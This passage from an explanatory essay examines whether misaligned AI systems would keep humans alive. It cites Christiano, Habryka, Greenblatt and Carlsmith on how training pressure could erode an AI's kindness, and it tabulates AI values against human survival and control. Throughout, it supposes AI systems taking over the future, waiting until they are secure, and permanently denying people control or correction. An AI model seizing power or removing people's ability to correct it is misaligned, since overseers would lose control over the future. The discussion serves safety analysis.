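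He adds that this happens only if kindness is a disadvantage in training. Suppose that in each round, the number of kind versions of a system falls relative to unkind ones in proportion to their disadvantage. Over 1,000 rounds, a disadvantage of one part in a billion would reduce their relative numbers by only a millionth, while a disadvantage of 1% would reduce them by more than 99.99%. Christiano accepts that a system trained for long enough on tasks where kindness is a significant liability will lose it. Whether kindness survives therefore depends largely on how often developers reward systems for getting results at other people's expense.

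Even without such pressure, unrelated training could weaken an AI's concern for people, as it did in the experiment on compassion for animals. Competition could also weaken it once AI systems design their own successors, because systems that devote no resources to people can expand slightly faster. But a patient system that cares about people could match its rivals until it is secure and then spare people, if they are still alive.

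A system might also reason its way out of pseudokindness. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, expects a mind to abandon the concept as it grows more powerful and revises its ideas. He compares this to people's concern for gods and spirits, which many of their descendants dropped when they stopped believing in them. A superintelligence might come to see "existing agents" and their "preferences" as equally confused ideas. Greenblatt replied that most people, even after much reflection, would probably still want to preserve those who don't want to die. This may be true of people, but it is weaker evidence about a mind that reflects differently.

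### Survival without control

Carlsmith separates the fear that AI systems will kill everyone from the fear that their values will determine the future. He imagines a group of law-abiding people who mainly want to make paperclips. They work hard and gradually acquire most of the world's wealth and power. Everyone else remains safe and has more than enough to live on, but most of the resources of the future go into paperclips. Carlsmith would consider that a catastrophic waste, though very different from murder. He stresses that he doesn't expect misaligned AI systems to behave like this.

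A system's concern for people could secure some of the things they want without the rest:

| What the system cares about | Would people survive? | Would they live well by their own standards? | Would they keep control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human species | Some of them | Not necessarily | No |
| Every person now alive | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Whatever people wish for at the moment | Perhaps not for long | Only if they wish wisely | Only through their wishes |
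| What people want, within a small share of resources | Yes | Probably | Only over their share |
| People's ability to correct the system | If they use it well | If they use it well | Yes |

An AI that cares less about people may preserve them in a worse form. Greenblatt estimates that preserving Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as digital copies might take about a trillionth. An AI willing to use a share between those figures might scan everyone's brain and let the oceans boil. If it cared slightly more, it might keep people's bodies alive in shelters.

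A system might keep people alive because doing so takes few resources, but that argument doesn't extend to leaving them in control. Keeping people alive might take a billionth of the resources a system could obtain, while letting them decide the future could prevent it from achieving nearly all its other goals. In the basin, a system with a small concern for the villagers might build them warm houses on higher ground and respond to every complaint about the heating, but never again let them decide where the river should go.
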